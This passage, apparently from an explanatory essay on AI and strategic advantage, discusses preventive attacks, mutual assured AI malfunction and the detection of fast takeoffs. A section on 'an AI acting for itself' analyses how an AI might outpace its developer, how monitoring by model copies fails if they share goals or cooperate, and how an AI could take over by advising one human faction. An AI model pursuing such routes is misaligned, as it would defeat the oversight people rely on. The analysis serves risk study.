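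Rivals might also act before the leader becomes too strong. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI brings gradual benefits, because war would harm it more than falling somewhat further behind. But if it expects AI to give its opponent a sudden, decisive advantage, it may decide to strike while it still can. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI similarly concludes that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. Governments are therefore more likely to try to prevent the outcome described in Yudkowsky's fifth link if they find it convincing.

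Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making such action a policy, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as an AI version of nuclear deterrence, in which any country that bids aggressively for sole dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Critics worry that it could lead to war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience over threats of attack, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience.

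Any policy of early action requires rivals to notice the danger in time. Satellites can reveal a new data centre and even whether its cooling fans are turning, as Cottier and Bye's estimate shows, but not how intelligent the software inside is. A software intelligence explosion would need no new buildings. Governments might detect one by spying on the developer or studying its products, but they would also have to agree on what they had found and decide what to do. They could do that during a two-year takeoff, but not during one that lasted several hours.

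Other AIs would have less trouble than people in keeping up with the leader's speed. In a 2007 talk that a commenter on Katja Grace's guide transcribed, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro hoped for a large community of AIs and people living under a shared constitution. He thought people would be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another. Such monitoring could work while the leader was less than twice as capable as the others, especially if the others had most of the chips. It would be much less reliable if the leader were 64 times as capable, and it would fail whatever the gap if the AIs cooperated against people.

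### An AI acting for itself

Most of this research concerns a country or company that uses AI, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns an AI that holds power itself. A country already has territory, an army, factories and perhaps nuclear weapons, and a company has money and legal rights. An AI acting for itself has only what it can take or what people will give it.

The AI would also have to get ahead of its own developer. A six-month lead over other companies doesn't put the AI ahead of the company that built it, which has the same model, runs other copies of it and controls the computers it runs on. The developer could use those copies, or older models it trusts more, to watch the AI for signs of trouble. This check is weaker if all the copies share the same unwanted goal, or if the developer has come to rely on the AI for its security.

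An extremely capable AI also may not be a single agent. Katja Grace points out that the copies of an AI might together far outperform humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people would control them and use them for different purposes. Wide use would give the AI an advantage only if the copies worked together, since they would then already have access to companies and governments around the world.

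In other ways, an AI would be better placed than a government. Its copies might cooperate without the disputes and leaks that trouble human organisations. It might also take risks that people would refuse. As another commenter on the guide says, the United States would probably not have accepted a 50% chance of destruction in return for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but an AI with different goals might. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose. People could threaten an AI's data centres, but this would be less of a deterrent if the AI had copies elsewhere. Bostrom also expected that an AI able to dominate the world would be more likely than people in the same position to set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

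An AI might make up for its lack of physical means by joining someone who has them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, suggests in a comment on Katja Grace's guide that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. He compares this to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred men and drew in many local allies. Other commenters stress how much the Spanish owed to those allies and to diseases to which local people had no immunity. The comparison supports the idea that a small force with better technology and strategy can defeat a far larger one. It gives less support to a takeover within weeks, since Cortés needed about two years to defeat the Aztecs and his allies did most of the fighting.
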